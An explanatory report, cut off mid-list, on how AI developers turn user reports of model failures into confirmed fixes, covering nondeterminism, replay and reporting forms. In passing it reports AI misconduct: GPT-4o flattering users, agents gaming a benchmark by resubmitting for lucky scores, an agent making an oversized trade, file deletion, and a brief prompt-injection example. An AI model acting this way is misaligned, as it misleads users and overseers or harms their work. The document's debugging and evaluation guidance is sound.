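# How AI developers turn user reports of model failures into confirmed fixes

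## The path from a complaint to a confirmed fix

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, learn about many of their products' faults from users. A user may report that a chatbot flatters, that it switches to the wrong language mid-answer, or that a coding assistant deleted files. These are behavioral failures, meaning outputs or actions that break the developer's stated aims or a user's reasonable expectations, whatever the technical cause. The developer then has to take in the report, triage it (sort it by severity, credibility and likely cause), reproduce the failure under known conditions, find the cause, fix it, confirm the fix and reply to the user. Software companies have handled bug reports this way for decades, but AI models make several steps harder because the same request can produce a different answer each time and the fault often lies outside the model.

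In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, began to report that it had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices, as if it had lost track of why it was doing a task. Some users reported this through a feedback command in the program, and others posted about it online. Complaints like these give engineers very little information. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

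Triage went slowly. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Three product changes were affecting different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The change that caused the forgetfulness probably also caused seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. OpenAI had a similar problem in October 2025 with Codex, its coding assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team was soon triaging more than 100 reports a day.

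Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the forgetfulness in their own work or with the company's evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Diagnosis took more than a week. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on each new turn the model has a record of why it made its edits. On March 26, Anthropic had shipped a change meant to make resuming an idle session cheaper by dropping old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a coding mistake, Claude Code dropped it again on every later turn.

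Anthropic released the fix on April 10. On April 23 it replied publicly to its users, thanked those who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It named the release that contained the fix but gave no figure for how often sessions had gone wrong before or after it. The missing figure matters less for this kind of mistake, because an engineer can check directly that the reasoning now stays in the conversation. However, reading the code does not show whether users still find the assistant forgetful.

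### Why a model fault is a rate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the top choice. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j.

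In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service assistant that can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0), or deny the request (−1.0). It looks up the order 86.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 63.7% at 1, and 45.3% at 2. Suppose customers complain about the denials. The probability of a denial rises from about 0.1% to 1.9% to 7.9% across the same temperatures, even though the model hasn't changed. In a real system, a single different token can mean a different action, and it also affects later tokens because the model computes each one from the text so far.

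At a temperature of 1, an engineer who reruns the customer's request once will see nothing wrong about 98 times in 100. One clean rerun after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, because the result would be clean just as often if nothing had changed. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical answers, since other requests on the same server can slightly shift the model's token scores.

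With an ordinary software bug, one failing input and one passing rerun are usually enough to confirm a fix. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from Python projects on which developers test coding models. A repair counts if the tests that failed now pass and no existing test breaks. Some ordinary bugs are intermittent, often because of timing, but model failures usually are. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed), so three clean runs are poor evidence that anything has improved. The developer therefore needs a failure rate, which is the share of runs, requests or sessions in which the failure occurs. The rarer the failure, the more runs it takes to measure that rate.

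The forgetfulness fault is a slightly awkward example here because the code failed consistently, but users saw the effects only some of the time. Once a session had crossed the idle threshold, the program discarded reasoning on every turn. However, many sessions never went idle, and a model can presumably often do sensible work with some of its reasoning missing.

### Four places where the cause may lie

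Some faults lie in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes to training had combined to cause this. The quickest full repair for such a fault is to roll back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours in this case, but a rollback also discards whatever the update had improved. Retraining keeps those improvements but is much slower. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and OpenAI found the source only after it had released GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favored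 metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI could remove the reward and filter the training data, but that helps only models trained afterwards.

Faults in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, are the fastest to repair. The developer can edit or delete a sentence and get the change to users within hours. OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap against the flattery, then began the rollback on Monday. The prompt can also cause the failure. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that capped the length of the model's messages, and the quality of its coding fell. Engineers traced the drop to that line by ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect, and they took it out on April 20.

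The forgetfulness came from the harness, the program that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and enforces permissions. A fix to the harness is a normal code change and can ship within days of a diagnosis. If the harness runs on users' own machines, they get the fix only when they update.

That leaves the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. The Codex team found that some of its older machines gave slightly worse results and took them out of service. It also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and the team expected to ship a fix within a couple of days. Such faults can go unidentified for a long time. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, one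 from August 5 to September 4 and the other from August 26 to September 5.

The symptom of a failure is a poor guide to where the bug is. A bug in the sampling code caused a model to break into Korean, which looked like a training problem. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) assigned a root cause to each of 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They attributed 10.0% to the AI's logic and behavior, 21.4% to errors in connecting to other services, 15.9% to configuration, and 6.5% to mishandled session state, the category that includes forgetfulness.

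The 10% figure probably understates how many complaints about behavior come from the weights. The bugs came from the tools' public code repositories, where people go to report broken programs, and Zhang and colleagues did not count an occasional wrong answer from the model as a bug. But their 385 cases of AI behavior include 80 in which the tool misidentified the available model or the user's subscription, which doesn't sound like a training problem. At least for coding assistants, an engineer who starts by blaming the weights will be wrong more often than not.

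### Four tests of a confirmed fix

No industry norm says when a developer may call a behavioral failure fixed. A working standard of four tests will serve here, put together from things that developers and researchers already do in part. A repair is a confirmed fix if:

1. the failure rate, measured before and after, has fallen;
2. the repair also works on variants of the case that nobody used in making it;
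3. it does no new harm elsewhere;
4. it persists in the product people use and in later versions.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an unusually full before-and-after comparison after retraining ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of OpenAI's guidelines became 65% less common in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations of the same kind, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. The failure rate on the test therefore fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, so the test result alone would have overstated the improvement in real use.

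The estimate for real use is also uncertain. About 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. So the direction of the change seems well supported, but its exact size seems much less so.

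Testing a fix on unseen variants matters because it may work only on the reported example. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including flattery and deception, in small open models. The agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When agents worked against a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. A developer who repairs a model using only one user's transcript has even less data than a single benchmark provides.

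The experiment also showed how a failure rate can seem to fall by luck. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model so that random variation might produce a better score. An engineer can do the same thing unintentionally by rerunning a test until it passes.

To check for harm elsewhere, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They concede that their methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure. This seems to be the hardest of the four tests to pass with confidence, because a developer can only check for harms it has thought of. The cap on message length in Claude Code had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them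 showed a 3% drop. Another of that spring's three faults began as a response to complaints. Users had said that the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking, so Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. One partial remedy is to test in both directions. When Anthropic worked on web search in its chatbot, it wrote some test questions that called for a search and others that the model should answer from what it already knew.

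A fix also has to keep working after it ships. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and commercial models go through a lot of further training. Developers usually guard against losing a fix with regression tests, which are stored tests they rerun after every change to catch anything that used to work and now fails. Anthropic recommends turning users' reports into test cases and says a regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time. OpenAI likewise added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models.

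A stored test can detect that an old fault has returned, but it does not fix it. By the time OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions, and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction for users who want them back.

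## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and how many repeat runs a test needs

A developer measuring a failure rate has to run the same request many times, and the answers will differ from run to run. Some of this variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

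All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both continuations are correct, but the text that followed differed between the two groups, which later split further. When the company replaced some of the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic and reran the experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical.

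### How a busy server changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The other two 4s are lost to rounding in the same way, so the total is 1000. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

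Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and got exactly the same result every time. A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs of the same prompt is that a GPU has many cores working at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. The lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

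The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server processes requests together in batches to make far better use of the chip, and the batch size depends on how many requests are active at that moment. The batch size affects how kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, divide up their work. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two processors to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers above, the two orders give 1010 and 1000. So a request can get slightly different token scores because someone else's request arrived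 at the same time, even though no information passes between the two.

Usually this has no visible effect, because one token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes one such reversal 280 tokens into an answer. One token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, another token then ranked first, and the rest of the text was different. The prompt was running alone, and the variation came from a default routine on Nvidia's H100 chip, disappearing when the researchers disabled that routine. Batching, though a major cause of the problem, is therefore not the only one.

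Once two answers to the same prompt differ by a token, the rest of their text rarely matches. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it.

The effect also occurs at temperatures above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on four models while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. So in ordinary use, server load slightly changes the odds each time a token is sampled, although the random sampling itself presumably causes much more variation.

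Changes in server load may not affect a failure rate very much. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model the same 1,319 grade-school math problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Load can make an individual failure appear or disappear while leaving the overall rate almost unchanged. This is mainly a nuisance for an engineer trying to reproduce one particular complaint. It is more serious when the output is an action. Qi and colleagues describe a test of 188 requests that required the model to call a function. Two of the calls changed when only the batch shape changed.

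### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It had to rewrite three operations: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest to rewrite. With a long text, an ordinary kernel divides the earlier tokens into as many equal pieces as will keep the chip busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

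Deterministic software is slower because the kernel can no longer use the fastest division of work for each batch. On a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, then adopted these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% in deterministic mode, which it recommends mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, so they can exactly repeat an answer sampled at a temperature above zero. According to *Vosti* (2026), repeatable answers require a consistent scheduler and cache as well as invariant kernels, because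 the scheduler and cache determine which tokens and stored results the kernels receive.

Slowing every request is hard to justify if only a few debugging requests need exact repetition. In an extreme case that Gond and colleagues measured in SGLang, eleven ordinary requests ran at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the combined speed fell to about 415. Several designs from 2026 try to avoid slowing the whole batch.

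LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates tokens with the fast kernels and checks them by periodically recomputing the latest ones in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If they don't, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. In the eleven-request test it ran at 911 tokens per second.

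CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary kernels but controls the batch size. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size, such as 256, while generating answers. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, processes prompts together but puts them in rows of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, so the length of a neighboring prompt no longer affects the output. When the same request was run twice alongside different neighbors, the two texts matched in only 52.59% of pairs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels and holds constant the few settings that let the batch influence which kernel runs.

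| Design | Cost its developers measured | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | About 3% longer median response time when 2% of requests need exact repetition | Many such requests at once; Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed it |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms for one generation step, against 19.4 ms for standard kernels and 88.4 ms for batch-invariant ones | Few simultaneous requests, because most of the batch is then padding |
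| BlockLock | 0.5–0.8% longer in PyTorch and 5.4–6.9% longer in vLLM, two common software frameworks | Prompts of very uneven length; 43.5% longer in one code-editing test |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the standard time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for built-in deterministic modes | Traffic unlike the traffic it was tuned on; up to 4.17 times as long as with the right tuning |

These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Comparisons between rival systems also need care. For example, Qi and colleagues timed a CoRun-style system at more than three times BlockLock's latency, but with four requests at a time, and Zhao and colleagues designed CoRun for servers that are nearly full. Still, the slowdown from exact repetition seems to have fallen a long way since the first version, which more than doubled the running time.

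All of these designs guarantee the same output only on the same type of chip, with the same software version and the same division of the model across chips. An engineer who reruns a request from a bug report on a different type of chip may get a different answer, even with one of these designs switched on.

### What an exact replay can't measure

Exact repetition helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If the same input always gives the same output, an engineer can remove one line of the system prompt and know that any change in the answer came from removing that line. Without exact repetition, some answers would have changed even with the line left in. Gond and colleagues note that exact repetition also helps isolate bugs that arise only with particular batches.

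But an exact replay either always fails or never fails, while users see the failure only some of the time. The toy customer-service assistant in the previous section denied 1.9% of requests at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, it would always look up the order, because that option has the highest score. An engineer who tested only at zero would see no denials and conclude that the customers were mistaken.

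Lowering the temperature can distort an average as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing it to get steadier scores. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across the questions from one third to one, so it averages 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is right on every question where its chance was above one half, which is three quarters of them. The score rises to 75% and the failure rate falls from 33% to 25%, although the model has not changed.

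A deterministic mode often runs different kernels from the production system where users saw the failure, or groups requests differently, so a deterministic replay may never trigger a fault in the serving stack, such as a bug in a production kernel. It makes sense to use exact replay to look for the cause, and to measure the failure rate separately, with random draws and production settings.

### Replaying an agent's session

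Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so a failure such as a deleted file may come at the end of a long chain of steps. If a developer runs the opening prompt again, the agent may take different steps because a web page has changed, a file is gone or the date is different.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) says a recording of a failed session should hold every exchange with the model, every tool call and its result, the order of events, and the configuration of the task and the program. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the state of the environment, the tool definitions, and the sampling settings the program actually sent, which may differ from the ones someone requested. It also warns that setting a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will return the same answer again.

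With such a recording, an engineer can replay the session without calling the model, since the recording supplies every answer. This reproduces the incident exactly but can't test a repair, because the repaired code never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by replaying part of the session from the recording and running the rest live. In one of its test cases, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent mistakes dollars for shares and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The engineer replays the model's mistaken first decision from the recording and runs the trading tool live with a new limit on order size. If the tool blocks the order, the repair works on this case, and the recording can then serve as a regression test.

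Chawla and Koul tried this on six such incidents. In all six, the partly live tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, while fully recorded tests, which took everything from the recording, failed on both. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect damage. The partly live tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, and the fully recorded tests caught none. A recording covers only one path through the code, and 110 of the 141 changes that the partly live tests missed made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them.

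The evidence is fairly thin, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used a scripted stand-in for the model. The method also suits repairs to the harness and tools much better than repairs to the model. A retrained model may take a different first step and then make a request that isn't in the recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for an explicit rule for such requests, and distinguishes a replay with frozen responses from a live rerun, where both the agent and the outside world can change.

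Engineers need to restore files between repeat runs of a test, because the agent changes them as it works. Otherwise, each run starts from whatever the previous one left behind. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context together with its working folder after each step. It can go back to an earlier step, restore deleted files and remove new ones. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, so an engineer investigating a wrongly sent email or payment needs a simulated version of that service. Chronicle has a similar gap, because its recording of a tool's inputs leaves out anything the tool reads by itself, such as the clock or a database.

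*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) also notes that companies change their hosted models over time, so running a session again later "is a new experiment, not a reproduction". This is a bigger obstacle for users than for developers, who can keep the old weights, prompts and server software. Recordings also create a privacy risk, because they copy the user's prompts and files, which may contain passwords or personal data. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything, but a developer who removes too much may also remove whatever caused the failure.

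### How many clean runs are enough

Once the engineer can run the test, they must decide how many times to run it. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of runs and that the runs are independent. The probability that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. This is also the chance of seeing n clean runs after a repair that did nothing. By convention, a chance of 5% or less is low enough.

Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, a developer needs about 3/p runs, where p is the failure rate.

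- For a failure rate of 50%, the minimum that one bug bounty requires for a reproducible fault, five clean runs are enough. Four would occur by luck 6.3% of the time and five only 3.1%. (The shortcut gives six, because it is less accurate when p is large.)
- For the customer-service assistant that denies 1.9% of requests, it takes about 157.
- For a fault in 0.25% of sessions, the upper limit OpenAI gave for the language-switching bug in Codex, it takes about 1,200.

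The same numbers apply when an engineer is trying to reproduce the fault before repairing it. It takes about 1,200 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.25% of runs. After 100 attempts the chance is only 22%, so failing to reproduce a rare fault in 100 tries is only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

If 1,200 runs after a repair produce no failures, the failure rate is probably now below 0.25%, but the fault may still be there. If the repair had only cut the rate from 0.25% to 0.05%, 1,200 runs would still produce no failures 55% of the time.

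The formula assumes that the test conditions match those in which users met the failure, and that the engineer decides on the number of runs in advance. Both assumptions are easy to break. If a fault occurs only on certain machines, 1,200 runs on a healthy machine are no evidence that it has been fixed. If the failure rate is 50%, a set of five runs will all pass by luck 3.1% of the time, but an engineer who keeps running new sets until one is clean has a 27% chance of getting one within ten sets.

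### Telling a better version from a luckier one

Many repairs reduce a failure without eliminating it, so there will be failures both before and after. The developer then has to compare two rates, and this usually takes far more runs. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of independent runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

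The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, meaning it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell a success rate of 70% from one of 67%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 runs of each version. For 70% against 60%, it gives only about 350, because it divides by the square of the gap. Small gaps can matter in practice, as the 3% drop caused by Claude Code's cap on message length did.

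A single run of a whole test set can't settle a gap like this. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rates from three complete runs of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a three-point gap could fairly easily be chance. Some of the noise comes from the scoring. When an AI judge graded the same transcripts three times, its totals had a standard deviation of 0.95 points in one case and 0.79 in another.

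Developers can need fewer tasks if they use pairing, which means running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Only tasks on which the versions disagree help show which is better. If the share of those tasks is d and the gap in success rates is δ, the number of tasks needed is 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ². Two versions with success rates of 70% and 67% would disagree on about 43% of tasks if their results were unrelated, and the formula then gives the same 3,760 as before. If they disagree on only 10%, about 865 tasks are enough. Xin and colleagues used a paired method, McNemar's test, to check whether Detent was as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode, and found no significant difference on the 1,319 math problems.

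Random sampling limits how much pairing can help, since even two runs of the same version will disagree on some tasks. Miller's formula for paired tests separates the two sources of noise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks, ω² measures how much the true gap between versions A and B varies from task to task, σ² is the average variation between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, Miller finds that it takes 969 tasks to detect a gap of three points. If σ² is 1/6 for each version, a value Miller uses in another example, a test with one run per task needs about 3,880 tasks. Ten runs per task reduce this to about 1,260 tasks, but increase the runs of each version from about 3,880 to about 12,600. That may still be worthwhile for a developer with a limited number of real transcripts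 to test with.

However, ten runs of one task are less informative than single runs of ten different tasks, because they measure the model's performance only on that task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a rule for the size of this effect. With R runs per task, treating every run as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If a developer runs 376 tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 3,760 runs estimate one version's success rate only about as precisely as 680 independent runs would. Pairing, which compares two versions on the same tasks, recovers part of the lost precision because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing ρ alongside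 an agent's score, which would let readers make this correction themselves.

Related tasks cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The mistake seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

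The easiest way to get unseen variants of a complaint for testing a repair is to reword the original prompt, but the model may handle all the rewordings alike. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore treats each question and its paraphrases as one cluster when it estimates the error. One hundred rewordings of a single user's prompt can show that the repair doesn't depend on the exact wording, but they give much less information about other users' complaints than 100 separate reports would.

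## What reporting forms ask for: a survey of twelve systems

An engineer can rerun a failure under the user's conditions only if someone recorded them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They then built their own form, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI).

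Four of the 12 systems take reports for AI developers, two for OpenAI and one each for Anthropic and Google. The rest belong mainly to security organizations and public databases of AI failures. The survey includes no feedback commands inside products, such as the one some Claude Code users used to report its forgetfulness, so it is a better guide to formal reporting than to everyday complaints.

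### Flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability

Many forms accept only certain kinds of problem, so a reporter has to know which kind they have. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have caused harm yet. An incident is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", and security professionals call it a "vulnerability".

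Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes files outside the folder it was told to clean. This is a flaw, and also a hazard, because someone may lose work. When a user does lose work, that is an incident. If an outsider can trigger the deletion by hiding instructions in a web page, a security team would call the flaw a vulnerability.

Three of the four developer forms accept only reports of vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, accepts reports of safety incidents. A complaint that an assistant has become forgetful doesn't fit any of them. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction. It counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if the problem is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious people a way to cause near-term harm, and has a feasible technical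 fix. Most problems with model behavior count as "behavioral flaws". Flattery would presumably be one of these, however harmful, since it needs no attacker.

### What the forms collect

The forms vary enormously in length. The ranges below arise because some questions appear only after certain answers.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
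|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| AIAAIC, a public incident database | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| Google, AI vulnerability program | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| Anthropic, form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
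| CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates security reports | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| OECD, a framework for governments | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |

Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. The OECD's 29-field form covers more than MITRE's 53-field form, and OpenAI's seven-field security form covers more than its longer content form. Only the CERT and Google forms ask about public disclosure, although report recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities.

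The most serious gap in the forms, for anyone trying to reproduce a failure, is detail about the system. Most forms ask for the model's name but leave the version, mode and access route to an open text box or omit them. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface (API) or inside another company's product.

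If a report omits the model version, an engineer may test different weights from the ones the user had. If the fault then doesn't appear, an update may have removed it, or it may be too rare to show up in the test. Users of an online service often can't see which version they have. The mode matters because a model that reasons at length before answering bases its answer partly on that reasoning, so its failure rate may differ.

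The access route determines the system prompt and the harness, and sometimes the serving stack. The line that made Claude worse at coding in April 2026 was in Claude Code's system prompt, so an engineer who sent the same request directly to the API would have missed its effect. Location matters less for reproducing a failure, and developers want it mainly because legal duties vary by country.

These gaps multiply the number of runs needed to reproduce a failure. If a report doesn't specify which of three versions, two modes and three access routes the user had, there are 18 combinations to test. Reproducing a failure that occurs in 1.9% of runs then takes about 2,800 runs instead of 157.

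### A poor report rewritten

Here is an invented complaint about a coding assistant with the same fault that Claude Code had in the spring of 2026:

> Your assistant has become useless. It forgets everything.

An engineer could do much more with this version:

> On April 2 at about 14:20 UTC, I was using release 2.4 in the editor extension, with the default model and high reasoning. After leaving the session open over lunch for about 80 minutes, I asked the assistant to finish renaming a function. It undid one of its own edits and asked why the function needed a new name. We had settled that in the morning, and I expected it to continue with the plan. I tried ten more sessions. It lost the plan in four of the five I left idle for over an hour, and in none of the five I kept active. I lost about 20 minutes of work. I've attached the session ID, and I haven't posted about this publicly.

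The comparison between idle and active sessions is the most useful part because it suggests the problem is in how the program handles a returning user. If idling made no difference, all four failures would fall in the idle group only about 2.4% of the time (5 of the 210 ways to place four failures among ten sessions).

Few users would run that experiment. They could easily mention the lunch break, but they have no reason to think it matters, and a general form is unlikely to have a question about it. The session ID is therefore especially valuable, because it lets the developer look up the release, the settings and the idle time in its own logs, if it keeps them and its privacy rules allow staff to read them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something better than a text box for this, such as an automatically generated link to the session.

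### The proposed form, step by step

FLARE-AI takes a reporter through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

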